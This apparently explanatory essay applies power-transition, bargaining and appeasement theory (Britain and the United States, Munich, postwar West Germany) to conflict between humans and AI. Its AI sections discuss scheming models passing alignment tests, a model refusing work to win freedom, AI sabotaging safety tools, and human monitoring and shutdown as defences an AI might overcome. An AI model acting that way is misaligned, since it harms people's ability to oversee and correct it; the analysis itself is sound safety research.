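The evidence supports modest confidence that expected shifts in power can lead to war. Leaders often fear a rival's growth, and some have given that fear as a reason for war. But the two broad statistical tests disagree, and the one with the better measure finds that war is more likely when a shift is expected, though still uncommon. The theory predicts that most shifts will pass peacefully, so a weak average effect is no reason to reject it.

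There is a stronger case that very large, fast and visible shifts are dangerous. States have repeatedly planned to attack nuclear programmes, and their plans have changed with estimates of how close a rival was to the bomb. Even so, the United States allowed the Soviet Union and China to become nuclear powers, and Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria stayed limited. Expecting such a shift makes an attack considerably more likely, especially between states that have already fought, but usually no attack follows.

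These cases support the direction of the effect, but they don't establish whether a shift in power becomes dangerous at 10 percentage points or at 25. To apply Powell's condition, researchers would have to estimate what the two sides would save by keeping the peace, and they have much less evidence for that than for the size of armies or economies.

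## Is a rising power dangerous only if it dislikes the existing order?

A rising state's intentions hardly matter in the bargaining model, as in Fearon's account of Russia before 1914. Power transition theory, which is older, holds instead that a state's rise is likely to lead to a great war only if that state is dissatisfied with the international order. If this is right, a contented neighbour could grow stronger without threatening anyone, and so perhaps could an AI that shared human goals.

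### A pyramid of states

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. Organski and Kugler compared it with the older idea of a balance of power in *The War Ledger* (1981; first published 1980). They picture the world's states as a pyramid, with the strongest at the top and the other great powers just below. The leading state and its supporters create the international order and take most of the benefits. A state that grows strong later had no say in that order and usually gets only a small share of the benefits. If it expects to keep growing, it may decide it would do better in the leader's place.

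Organski and Kugler argue that a leader far ahead of everyone else is safe because no challenger could win, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up. Balance-of-power theorists think nearly the opposite, that equal strength keeps the peace and the stronger side is the likely attacker. Organski and Kugler also trace a state's power mainly to its economy and its government's ability to draw on it, so a rival cannot easily offset another state's rise by finding new allies.

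Later researchers defined parity as the point where the challenger has 80% of the leader's power. A challenger that starts with half the leader's power and grows 3% a year faster would reach parity in about 16 years and overtake the leader in about 23.

In the bargaining model, the danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power rather than from parity or dissatisfaction with the existing order. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 5% to 35% in one round, and war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. The state would still be well short of parity, but if both states are very patient, the 30-point jump exceeds the 25-point threshold above which Powell's condition rules out a credible bargain. Suppose instead that a dissatisfied state stays level with the leader for 50 years. Power transition theory treats the whole period as dangerous, but in the bargaining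 model there is no shift in power to cause a war.

### Who attacks, and when

*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) reviews a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticises power transition theory. One reviewer, Jack Levy, points out that the theory's supporters have never settled who attacks or when. Organski first wrote that the challenger attacks before it catches up, to speed up its rise, though he also called it foolish to attack while still weaker. After studying more cases, he and Kugler concluded that the challenger attacks after overtaking the leader. By 2000, other researchers in the same school thought the risk was highest before the overtaking.

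In the bargaining model, the leader, not the challenger, has reason to act early. Supporters of the theory reply that a leader would not start a preventive war, because doing so would break its own rules and alarm its allies. Levy finds this unpersuasive, since allies who like the existing order should worry more about a new dominant power than about a broken rule. He regards an attack by the challenger and an attack by the leader as separate routes to war. Chan suggests that resentment, fear or desperation might explain why some challengers attack too early.

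Levy also says that the theory lacks an account of bargaining. It does not explain why the leader could not satisfy a dissatisfied challenger by offering it a larger share. One explanation is the commitment problem, since the challenger cannot credibly promise to be content with that share once it is stronger. Dissatisfaction might therefore determine how much a rising state will demand later, while the commitment problem prevents the two sides from settling that demand in advance.

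J. Patrick Rhamey, another of the reviewers, defends the theory by narrowing it. He says its core claim is only that parity makes war more likely, especially if one side is dissatisfied. Researchers can then settle the timing from evidence without giving up the theory. This is a fair defence of the general claim, but it leaves the theory of little help to a state deciding whether to prepare for an attack or avoid provoking one.

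### Counting the transitions

Wars between the strongest states are rare, so a few doubtful cases can change the result of any test. Organski and Kugler's cases included the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. Levy agrees with Chan that the first two do not belong, because none of the states involved was trying to replace Britain or remake the global order. The First World War is also a poor fit, since Germany mainly feared Russia, and its naval race with Britain was largely over by 1912. Levy thinks the balance of power in Europe is a better starting point for explaining both world wars.

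Graham Allison of Harvard popularised a simpler version of the idea as "Thucydides's Trap", named after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by his project, lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

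The ruling power starts the fighting in some cases and the rising power in others. Francis I of France, the ruling power, had his allies invade Habsburg lands after the Habsburg king Charles became Holy Roman emperor in 1519. In 1630 a rising Sweden invaded Habsburg-dominated Germany. Spain and Portugal avoided war in 1494 with a treaty dividing their overseas claims. They managed this partly because a pope who could excommunicate either king had stepped in, whereas Fearon's gunslingers had no one like that to restrain them.

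The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says its researchers tried to include every case since 1500. They followed the judgements of leading historians and relied on *The New Cambridge Modern History* where historians disagreed. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of national power. Graduate students and faculty at New York University re-examined the project and noted that it never formally defines a "rising" or "ruling" power. Another team could therefore follow the same method and produce a different list.

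*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) shows how much the choice of cases matters. Allison's project counted 12 wars in 16 cases, but its website named 14 more cases under consideration, of which only seven ended in war. Adding them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least 12 wars in 16 cases about 4% of the time, but at least 19 in 30 about 10% of the time. Of the seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century, only one led to war.

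Hanania's other main objection is that the project selects pairs of states that were already rivals. A state that grew quickly without challenging anyone would not appear on the list, so the list cannot show how often a rise leads to war. It also leaves out rivals whose relative strength stayed the same, so it cannot show whether the rise itself added to the risk. Allison accepts that 16 cases are too few to support a general law, but he has also written that, judging by the record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not.

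The same cases fit other explanations. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts them by whether the rivals had alliances. War followed in nine of the ten cases with alliances and in three of the six without. If alliances made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the pattern is weaker than it looks.

### What counts as satisfaction

Allison's list leaves out whether the rising power is satisfied with the existing order, the factor that distinguishes power transition theory. The usual example of a satisfied rising power is the United States, whose economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880 without a war. Supporters of the theory say that both countries benefited from the order Britain had built, and that British leaders worried less because they understood this. Levy finds this explanation plausible. But when Britain and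 the United States quarrelled over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, Britain also faced a greater threat from Germany, which gave it another reason to avoid war.

To use the theory for prediction, researchers have to measure satisfaction before they know whether there was a war. Otherwise they may call a state satisfied because it stayed at peace. They have compared states' alliances, assuming that a satisfied state will have allies similar to the leader's. They have also used the interest rates at which governments borrow. Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, compared several leading measures and found little correlation between them. If two measures each classed half of all states as dissatisfied and were unrelated, they would agree on only about half of the states.

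Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, argue that a rising state's dissatisfaction with its status is an important part of its overall dissatisfaction. They apply this argument to the war between China and Japan in 1894–95. A state might profit from the existing order and still resent its low rank, and trade figures and interest rates would not reveal that resentment.

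Debs and Monteiro object that scholars disagree about what causes dissatisfaction and how to measure it, and that the theory leaves open which side attacks. Chan criticizes its supporters for assuming, without checking, that the leading state is satisfied because it created the order. He argues that the United States has often tried to change the order it leads. Levy adds that some dissatisfied states may choose less risky ways of getting what they want. Satisfaction probably does matter, as the Anglo-American case suggests, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much.

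### Satisfaction and alignment

Goldstein mentions the theory only briefly in his paper on war between humans and AI. A rising side that is content with the status quo, perhaps because it trades profitably with its rival, may have less reason to renegotiate. The closest equivalent for AI is alignment. The theory would then suggest that an aligned AI could become very powerful without a conflict, and that a misaligned AI would be most dangerous when its power neared that of humans and it first had a fair chance of winning.

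Satisfaction is different from alignment, however. It depends on what a state gets from the existing order, while alignment depends on what an AI wants. A misaligned AI that cared only about high scores in training might be satisfied as long as humans supplied them. An aligned AI that cared about human welfare might be dissatisfied with laws or institutions that keep people poor. It might want to change them, and the governments responsible might see it as a threat.

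A leading state can try to make a rising one more satisfied with the existing order by treating it well, and Rhamey warns that treating China as a certain enemy could help make it one. Developers can try to shape an AI's goals directly through training, an option no leading state has had with a rival. If this worked reliably, it would remove the danger that power transition theory describes.

Training makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good goals. Developers reward a model for acting as if it shares their goals, and a scheming model would act the same way. Suppose 10% of models are misaligned and every aligned model passes a certain test. If half of the misaligned models also pass, a model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of them pass, the chance is about 9.5%, and the developers have learned almost nothing from the test. A rising state can hide its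 aims too, but its rivals can at least look at its alliances, its arms purchases and how it treats weaker neighbours.

An AI's goals may also change when developers replace one model with the next. If each new model had a 95% chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were aligned would be about 60%. The outcomes are probably not independent, because developers reuse methods and data, so both successful methods and hidden flaws may carry over from one model to the next.

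The speed of AI progress would leave less time to respond. Two rivals can be treated as near parity from when the challenger has 80% of the leader's power until the old leader has only 80% of the challenger's. If the challenger's power grows 3% a year faster than the leader's, this period lasts about 15 years, long enough for several governments to negotiate. If AI systems' power relative to humans doubled every year, the period would last less than eight months. Since nobody can measure that power well, humans might not notice that the period had begun.

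### Can a satisfied side vouch for its future?

A bargaining theorist would say that a rising side can be dangerous even if it is satisfied today, because it may want something different once it is stronger. In DiCicco and colleagues, Ja Ian Chong argues that even if China's leaders accept the existing order now, nothing prevents them from changing their minds later.

The earlier example in which the rising side's chance of winning jumps from 20% to 70% can show how strong this reply is. The declining side expects 6.4 from fighting now. If it currently holds 0.8 of each pie and the rising side stays satisfied with its 0.2 forever, peace is worth 8 to the declining side, so it has no reason to attack.

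Now suppose that in each round the rising side has some chance of becoming permanently dissatisfied, after which it uses its strength to bargain and leaves the declining side 0.44 of each pie. At a 5% risk per round, waiting is worth 6.9 to the declining side, and it keeps the peace. At 15%, waiting is worth 5.9, and it attacks. It starts to prefer attacking at a risk of about 9%. A satisfied rising side can therefore avoid an attack without guaranteeing what it will want in the future, as long as it makes a change sufficiently unlikely.

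How unlikely depends on what each side stands to lose. The table gives the highest risk per round that the declining side would accept. In the last two rows humans are the declining side, and they would lose little by trying to stop the AI while it is still weak.

| Situation | Share left after a change of heart | Highest acceptable risk per round |
|---|---|---|
| War destroys a fifth of the value | 0.44 | 8.9% |
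| War destroys a fifth of the value | Nothing | 2.8% |
| Stopping the AI destroys a fiftieth | Nothing | 0.2% |
| Stopping the AI destroys a fiftieth, but a satisfied AI would double every later pie | Nothing | 9.5% |

Satisfaction matters little in the third row because humans can protect nearly everything they have by acting early. It matters a lot in the last row because stopping an aligned AI would mean losing the benefits it would bring. The 9.5% in that row is probably too generous, since the model treats losing everything as no worse than an ordinary loss of the same size, and people would rightly be more cautious about a loss they could never recover from.

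If each round brings a new model, an alignment test that lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 5% would be good enough for the last row of the table, but the third row would require a test more than 20 times better.

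## When has giving way to a rising state kept the peace?

A declining state that doubts whether its rival will ever be satisfied can give the rival some of what it wants and see what it asks for next. Political scientists call this accommodation, and historians often call it appeasement. "Appeasement" once meant making peace or calming an angry person, and according to the History News Network, it became a term of criticism only in late 1938 or 1939, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia and then had to fight Germany anyway. A generation earlier, Britain had given way to the United States in one dispute after another, and the two countries stayed at peace.

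### Conceding to learn what a rival wants

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models a declining state that does not know its rival's aims. The state would rather concede if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it would rather fight soon, before it gets any weaker. Conceding gives it time to learn which kind of rival it faces, but its chances of winning a war fall in the meantime.

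In the running example of the pies, the rival has a 0.2 chance of winning today, war destroys a fifth of every pie, and the declining side expects 6.4 from fighting at once. Suppose the rival demands 0.2 of each pie. If that is all it wants, conceding is worth 8 to the declining side. If it wants everything, it will accept the concession and then demand more, and the declining side will have to fight one round later. If the rival's chance of winning has risen to 0.3 by then, the declining side gets 0.8 now and expects 5.6 from the later war, which together are worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.84 today. Conceding is therefore better if the chance that the rival's aims are limited is above about 26%.

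| Rival's chance of winning next round | Value of conceding if its aims are unlimited | Chance of limited aims needed to justify conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no shift) | 6.56 | Any |
| 0.3 | 5.84 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 5.12 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 4.40 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 2.96 | 68% |

If power is not shifting, a state loses nothing by making a trial concession, because it gets another round of peace and can still fight later at the same odds. The faster power shifts against it, the surer it must be about its rival before conceding.

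A declining state can also start with a small offer and raise it step by step. Powell calls these screening offers, because a rival that wants little settles early and one that wants more holds out. This works well if an acceptance is final. If the rival can accept a small offer today and reopen the dispute next year, it loses little by pretending to be easily satisfied, so its acceptance is weak evidence about its aims. The declining state learns more from the rival's next demand.

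### Conceding because there are other rivals

The usual objection to accommodation is that it encourages others to make demands. Economists make the same argument about a chain of shops that faces a new competitor in one town. If the chain accepts the newcomer, competitors in other towns will expect the same treatment, so the chain may start a ruinous price war in the first town to deter them.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, replies that this argument leaves out the limits on a state's resources. Suppose a state has ten divisions and two rivals, and needs six divisions to deter either one. If it fights the first rival and loses five divisions, it can no longer deter the second. If it concedes to the first, it still has all ten. Conceding need not damage its reputation. When the stakes are low and a war would use up a lot of resources, even a determined state would give way, so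 other rivals have no reason to think it weak.

Treisman's example of the opposite policy is Spain in the early seventeenth century. Its ministers believed that a defeat anywhere would bring down the whole empire, and fought on several fronts to protect its prestige. One of these wars, in Italy, drew money away from the Spanish army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628.

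Treisman uses his cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it, and one could probably find states that conceded and then collapsed. In his argument, conceding can make sense even if a rival's long-run aims are unlimited, as long as it asks for only a limited amount at a time, but never if the rival could use the concession to destroy the state in a single step.

### Britain gives way to the United States

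In 1895 President Grover Cleveland intervened in a dispute between Britain and Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. He warned that the United States would resist any British occupation of the disputed land "by every means in its power". The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, favoured a tougher reply, but Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain most of the land. But Britain had accepted that the United States had a say in the matter, which was what Cleveland wanted.

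The next dispute concerned a canal across Central America. A treaty of 1850 barred Britain and the United States from controlling such a canal alone, and in 1898–99 the United States threatened to abandon the treaty. The two governments negotiated a replacement in 1900, but the US Senate demanded changes that Britain rejected. In the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901, Britain accepted that the United States could build and run the canal by itself.

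The last of the three disputes was over the border between Alaska and Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry there in 1902. The following year, the two sides put the question to a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge. The British judge sided with the Americans on most points, and the Canadians refused to sign the award. Over the next few years, the Royal Navy brought ships home to face Germany and cut back its squadrons and dockyards in the Americas. British troops also left the Canadian naval ports of Halifax and Esquimalt.

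The historical literature offers at least four explanations for why these concessions kept the peace.

Treisman thinks Britain gave way to the United States probably mainly because it faced threats elsewhere. At its height, the Boer War kept 300,000 British troops in South Africa. Russia and France were allies, with a combined battle fleet almost as large as Britain's. They were the rivals Britain worried about most in the 1890s. Germany took their place only after 1900, so fear of Germany cannot explain the first concession. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan. Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down, although it had seen Britain retreat over Venezuela two years earlier. This is good evidence against the view that one concession always invites others to attack.

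**Limited American aims.** The United States made three demands of Britain in eight years, but each concerned an old dispute, and the United States did not use its gains to claim anything larger, such as Canada. Rock (2021) argues in *Appeasement in International Politics* that concessions are less likely to bring further demands when the state that receives them has strong reasons to stay on good terms. A rising state may insist on its most important aims and then give up lesser ones that are not worth a quarrel.

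The distance across the Atlantic made a war with the United States expensive for Britain and hard to win. It also meant that American growth threatened Britain's position in the Americas but not Britain itself. The abstract of *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* describes the American victories as the natural result of power and strategic advantage, and reports that they caused little resentment in Britain.

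**Shared language and institutions.** Britain and the United States had a common language and similar laws, and many people in both countries thought a war between them would be like a civil war. Shared culture cannot by itself explain why they stopped fighting, because they already had the language and much of the law in common when they fought in 1812. It may have made each side's promises easier to believe once they had other reasons to settle. Lasting peace between former enemies does not seem to require two modern democracies. Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* covers 20 cases since the thirteenth century, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from the book begins with five Iroquois tribes who formed a confederation in the fifteenth century and kept the peace among themselves for over 300 years.

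All four explanations predict the same outcome here, so the case cannot show which of them mattered most. Britain's other rivals explain why it conceded but not why the United States stopped making demands, which limited American aims seem to explain better. The Munich crisis is a useful comparison because the British government again had several enemies and too few forces, but faced a different kind of rival.

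### Munich

Germany began to rearm in 1933, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. Britain did not use force against any of these moves. Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give way, and on 30 September 1938, at a conference in Munich that excluded Czechoslovakia, they and Italy agreed that Germany could have the region.

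The Sudetenland contained the mountains and fortifications that Czechoslovakia relied on for its defence. Giving it up was a real instance of Fearon's river border example, in which a state that yields its own bank can no longer resist. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands without a fight. Germany gained the Czechoslovak army's large stocks of weapons, a thriving arms industry and raw materials that it would need in a long war.

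*The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) compiles estimates of how the balance changed. France had five divisions on the western front for every German one in 1938, but only two and a half a year later. Over that year Germany went from three tank divisions to six and almost completed its western border defences, which had been at an early stage. On a common index of military, industrial and demographic strength, Britain and France's combined share of the great powers' total went from 19% in 1934 to 18.5% in 1939, while Germany's rose from 14% to 24%.

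Many of these figures come from the work of the historian Williamson Murray, who argues that Britain and France would have won a war in 1938 with much smaller losses than they suffered in the war they fought. Nobody can test that claim, but the Czechoslovak army would probably have inflicted far heavier losses on Germany than the Polish army did the next year.

Britain did gain something from the delay. At the time of Munich, its air force relied mostly on obsolete fighters. By the outbreak of war, it had largely replaced them with Hurricanes and Spitfires and extended its radar system. The new fighters and radar helped it survive the German air attacks of 1940. But Germany could send fighters to escort its bombers in those attacks only because it had conquered France, and the year's delay had made that conquest easier.

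### Was Britain learning, or buying time?

Powell reads the 1930s as a case of screening, in which Britain and France made a series of growing concessions in the hope that one would satisfy Germany. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, wrote that this might be, but was not necessarily, the first step in an expansion to the east. After Germany occupied Prague, British leaders gradually lost hope that concessions would satisfy it. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

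Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, dispute the idea that Britain was trying to satisfy Germany in the 1930s. A state can also make one-sided concessions, they argue, to free itself to deal with a greater threat or to gain time to rearm and find allies. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi danger, expected to have to fight, and believed that the balance of power had moved in Germany's favour by 1936 but that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

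The two readings imply different British policies in March 1939. If Britain was only buying time, it should have continued to do so, since its rearmament was incomplete. Instead, it promised to defend Poland on 31 March, about two weeks after Germany occupied Prague, and gave up its plan to send only a tiny army to the Continent. This change suggests that British leaders learned something about Hitler's aims from the occupation. Until then he had claimed land where Germans lived, and the Czech lands did not fit that claim. But the occupation also made Germany stronger, which reduced the value of further delay, so a government that was only buying time might have changed course too.

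Ministers may not all have had the same reason for the policy. Treisman notes that Chamberlain seems to have had a realistic view of the Nazi threat from the start. In 1934, as chancellor of the exchequer, he proposed spending less on defending the empire and more on aircraft to deter Germany. In December 1937 the military chiefs warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. *When states appease* adds that Chamberlain had strong partisan and electoral incentives to spend at home. A shortage of money and forces explains all of this at least as well as uncertainty about Hitler does.

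Britain's plan to buy time relied on Germany waiting too. In the bargaining model, if Britain really was going to overtake Germany, Germany had a reason to fight before its chances got worse. Hitler told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead would shrink after that.

The plan's other weakness was that British rearmament was slower than Germany's. From the autumn of 1936, British intelligence reported that the German army and air force were growing faster than Britain and its allies could match. A February 1937 report estimated that the German army was growing by 15 divisions a year, while Britain planned to send two ill-equipped divisions to the Continent. Pischedda finds no sign that ministers disputed these reports, so they had not simply miscalculated. He thinks they overlooked the problem because of competition neglect, the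 habit of focusing on one's own progress and ignoring a competitor's.

At the Cabinet meeting of 22 March 1938, Chamberlain and Halifax argued against committing Britain to defend Czechoslovakia. One minister, whom the minutes do not name, accepted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He said that if Germany controlled central Europe, it might within a couple of years be able to win a long war. Other ministers replied that the air force would at least have modern aircraft in two years, but this did not answer his question about Britain's strength relative to Germany's.

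Pischedda's argument relies partly on what is missing from the minutes, which are only summaries. Ministers may also have had a defensible reason to look at Britain's own strength. If the country only had to survive a first assault and could then win a long war with the resources of its empire, the important question was whether its air defences were good enough. That plan still depended on Germany staying short of raw materials and France staying in the war, and the concession over Czechoslovakia made both less likely.

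### What would make it safe to give way to an AI?

The two cases suggest asking four questions before making a concession to an AI system: whether its demands are limited, whether the concession would strengthen it, whether humans would benefit from the extra time, and whether some other threat gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

**Are the demands limited?** British leaders could judge American aims from decades of conduct. The United States had been strong enough to threaten Canada since the 1860s but had not tried to conquer it. An AI model's record covers only months, during which its developers controlled it. Like the restraint of a disarmed country, the model's restraint may not last once it gains power. Developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations, which nobody could do with the United States, but a scheming model may suspect a test and behave well.

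Screening might work better with a weak AI than it did with Hitler. Germany could accept the Sudetenland and ask for more six months later. A model that expects its developers to replace it within months has little chance to renegotiate, so it has less to gain by accepting an offer it finds too small. A model that accepts the offer and confesses to being misaligned also gives up some of its power by confessing, whereas Germany gave up none by signing at Munich. The developers would learn less from a model that only said it was content.

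Developers would also have to consider what later models would conclude from a concession. Records of past concessions may end up in those models' training data, so every later model could know about them. If a company once gave an AI more freedom after it refused to work, later models might try the same. By Treisman's argument, a concession does no such harm if even a company that was ready to shut its models down would have made it. Such a company would still agree to record a model's objections, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

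**Would the concession add power?** Britain's concession on the Alaska border added little to American strength, while losing the Sudetenland removed Czechoslovakia's ability to resist. The Panama Canal made the United States stronger because its fleet could move quickly between two oceans, but Britain had already stopped trying to compete in that region. A concession that adds power can therefore still be safe if the conceding side no longer needs to resist there.

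Humans can't withdraw in this way from an AI that runs on the computers they depend on. Monitoring, access controls and the ability to shut a model down are the human equivalent of the Czechoslovak fortifications.

In both historical cases, another country bore much of the loss. Canada lost its claim in Alaska, and Czechoslovakia lost its independence. An AI company could likewise make a concession that keeps its own business running and puts most of the risk on people who had no part in the negotiation. Those people would have good reason to want a government involved.

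Delay can favor an AI even while human safeguards improve. Suppose the strength of the safeguards is 100 and the strength of an AI trying to get past them is 20. The safeguards improve by 50% a year, and the AI's strength doubles every year. After three years, the safeguards are at about 338 and the AI is at 160, so the humans' advantage has fallen from 5:1 to about 2:1. A company that looked only at its own safety team's progress would think that waiting had worked, as British ministers did when they counted their new aircraft.

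Britain could build weapons, train soldiers and look for allies without Germany's help. People cannot make themselves much more capable in a few years, so they would have to improve their tools and institutions. Many of the best tools would be AI systems, so the safeguards might improve as quickly as the AI does. But a misaligned AI could sabotage the tools it helped to build, a risk Britain did not face when it built radar. Delay is much more useful if humans can also slow the AI's improvement.

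**Is there a threat from a third party?** Britain gave way to the United States partly because it needed its ships elsewhere. A company worried about a competitor might similarly make concessions to its own AI. But a threat that leads one side to concede does not satisfy the other, and it could just lead to larger concessions. An outside threat helps most when both sides fear it. A current model and its developers might both fear a misaligned successor, for example, though their shared interest would last only until the successor arrived.

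The history of states is a weaker guide to how much harm a mistake with AI would do. When accommodation failed in 1939, Britain could still fight, and it won with its allies. The calculation at the start of this section changes a great deal if humans get no second chance to stop an AI. Suppose stopping it now would destroy a fiftieth of the value, leaving humans 9.8 out of 10, and the AI asks for only a hundredth of each pie. Humans keep 9.9 if the AI is content with that, but if it is not, the result depends on whether they can still stop it one round later.

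| Humans' chance of stopping the AI next round | Chance of limited aims needed to justify conceding |
|---|---|
| 100% | Any |
| 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 0% | 99% |

A tiny concession is a poor bet if it brings even a small loss of control. If a contented AI would double what there is to divide in every later period, the 99% in the last row falls to about 49%, but few people would accept nearly even odds of losing everything. As long as humans can still stop the AI, they can risk making the offer to see how it responds.

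## Can a rising power tie its own hands?

A rising side that wants to avoid an early attack has to promise restraint and also ensure that it would lose more than it gained by breaking that promise later.

In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that strong states have sometimes tied their own hands. He studies states that have suddenly gained a great deal of power by winning a major war. Such a state can dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or build an order that they accept. To build one, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry uses the term "strategic restraint" for a strong state's acceptance of institutional limits on its own power.

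He compares such an order to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result if the winner cannot use its time in office to take everything. In the same way, institutions among states can "limit the returns to power".

Institutions restrain a strong state partly by making its decisions open, so that other states can see a change of policy coming. They also give weaker states a voice, through shared councils or direct access to the strong state's officials. And they make leaving hard, because armies, industries and trade come to depend on the arrangement.

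### How costly leaving has to be

In the earlier example, a coming jump in the rising side's chance of winning, from 0.2 to 0.7, led to war. The rising side could get 5.6 by fighting after the jump, while the declining side could get 6.4 by fighting before it.

Now suppose the rising side first joins institutions and would lose 1.6 by breaking with them. Fighting in the next round would then bring it 4.0, so the declining side could keep 6.0. Waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the declining side, the same as fighting now. The rising side would gain from this arrangement, since 4.0 in the next round is worth 3.6 today and an immediate war would bring it only 1.6.

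The institutions can still let the rising side's share grow, but to 0.40 of each pie instead of 0.56. If the declining side thinks there is only an even chance that the rising side would lose anything by leaving, the loss has to be twice as large.

### The United States and West Germany after 1945

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO, and several alliances in Asia. George Kennan, a senior State Department planner, estimated in 1948 that the country had about half the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population.

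American officials wanted open trade, but Britain and other European countries feared a postwar depression and wanted more protection for their fragile economies. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, reports that the United States used its money to press them, but also moved a long way from its original proposals to get an agreement. European and Asian governments could lobby in Washington, and the separation of powers made it harder for any one American leader to turn on them suddenly. Many of these governments worried more that the United States would leave than that it would dominate them.

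West Germany comes closer to being a rising state that bound itself. In 1951 it agreed with France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to pool coal and steel, the industries that each would need to make war on the others. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call this kind of mutual restraint "co-binding". The Cold War soon led the United States to want a German army, only a few years after Germany had occupied most of its neighbours. A treaty of 1952, revised in October 1954, set out the rights that Britain, France and the United States would keep in West Germany, and the country joined NATO in 1955 with its forces inside an allied command. France accepted German rearmament on these terms. West Germany became the largest economy in Western Europe, and it never used force to reopen the settlement.

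West Germany bound itself only partly by choice. It began as an occupied country, and allied troops stayed. When people speculated in the 1950s that a future German leader might ask the Americans to leave, one Eisenhower official joked that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there. The Soviet threat also gave every member a reason to cooperate.

Ikenberry's reply is that the arrangement outlasted the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the American economy grew 26% between 1990 and 1998, against 17% for Europe and 7% for Japan. Balance-of-power theorists expected the allies to drift away from such a dominant partner, but the allies reaffirmed their alliances. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) had already credited this to binding institutions and American restraint. The political scientist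 William Wohlforth attributed it to American strength, which no coalition could have matched. Kenneth Waltz expected other states to eventually balance against the United States. The absence of balancing in the 1990s fits all three views, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

Older settlements give Ikenberry's theory only a little more support. A general security guarantee proposed after the Napoleonic Wars failed in 1815. He attributes this mainly to governments that were not democratic and so could not make binding commitments. In 1919 the leading Western powers were democracies, as his theory requires, but Woodrow Wilson's settlement also failed. Ikenberry blames Wilson's stubbornness and missed opportunities. He may be right, but that leaves 1945 as the only one of the three settlements that worked the way he describes.

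### Bismarck's restraint

Germany had shown restraint once before, without binding institutions. After it defeated France and unified in 1871, it was the strongest state in continental Europe. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, declared that it wanted no more territory in Europe. France remained hostile because Germany had annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, so Bismarck tried to keep it from gaining allies. He allied Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1879. In the Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, Germany and Russia each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. Germany fought no great power in the 19 years between unification and Bismarck's fall from power.

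Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890. The new government let the Reinsurance Treaty expire that year, although Russia wanted to renew it. By 1894 Russia and France were allies, and in 1898 Germany began to build a battle fleet that alarmed Britain.

The change of leaders does not explain all of this. Bismarck himself had threatened France in a war scare in 1875 and acquired colonies in Africa and the Pacific in the 1880s. In 1887 he stopped the German central bank from lending against Russian bonds, which pushed Russia towards French lenders. His successors could drop the main promise to Russia without immediate consequences, because the treaty ran for only three years and they could let it expire. The treaty was also secret, so it could reassure only Russia.

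### When rising states help declining ones

Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) explains a rising state's restraint by its interests rather than by institutions. He argues that a rising state supports a declining one that can help it against other great powers, and preys on one that can't. How far it goes depends partly on how well the declining state can still defend itself. After 1945 the United States supported Britain, which was useful against the Soviet Union. By 1990 the Soviet Union was the declining state, and the United States took advantage of its weakness.

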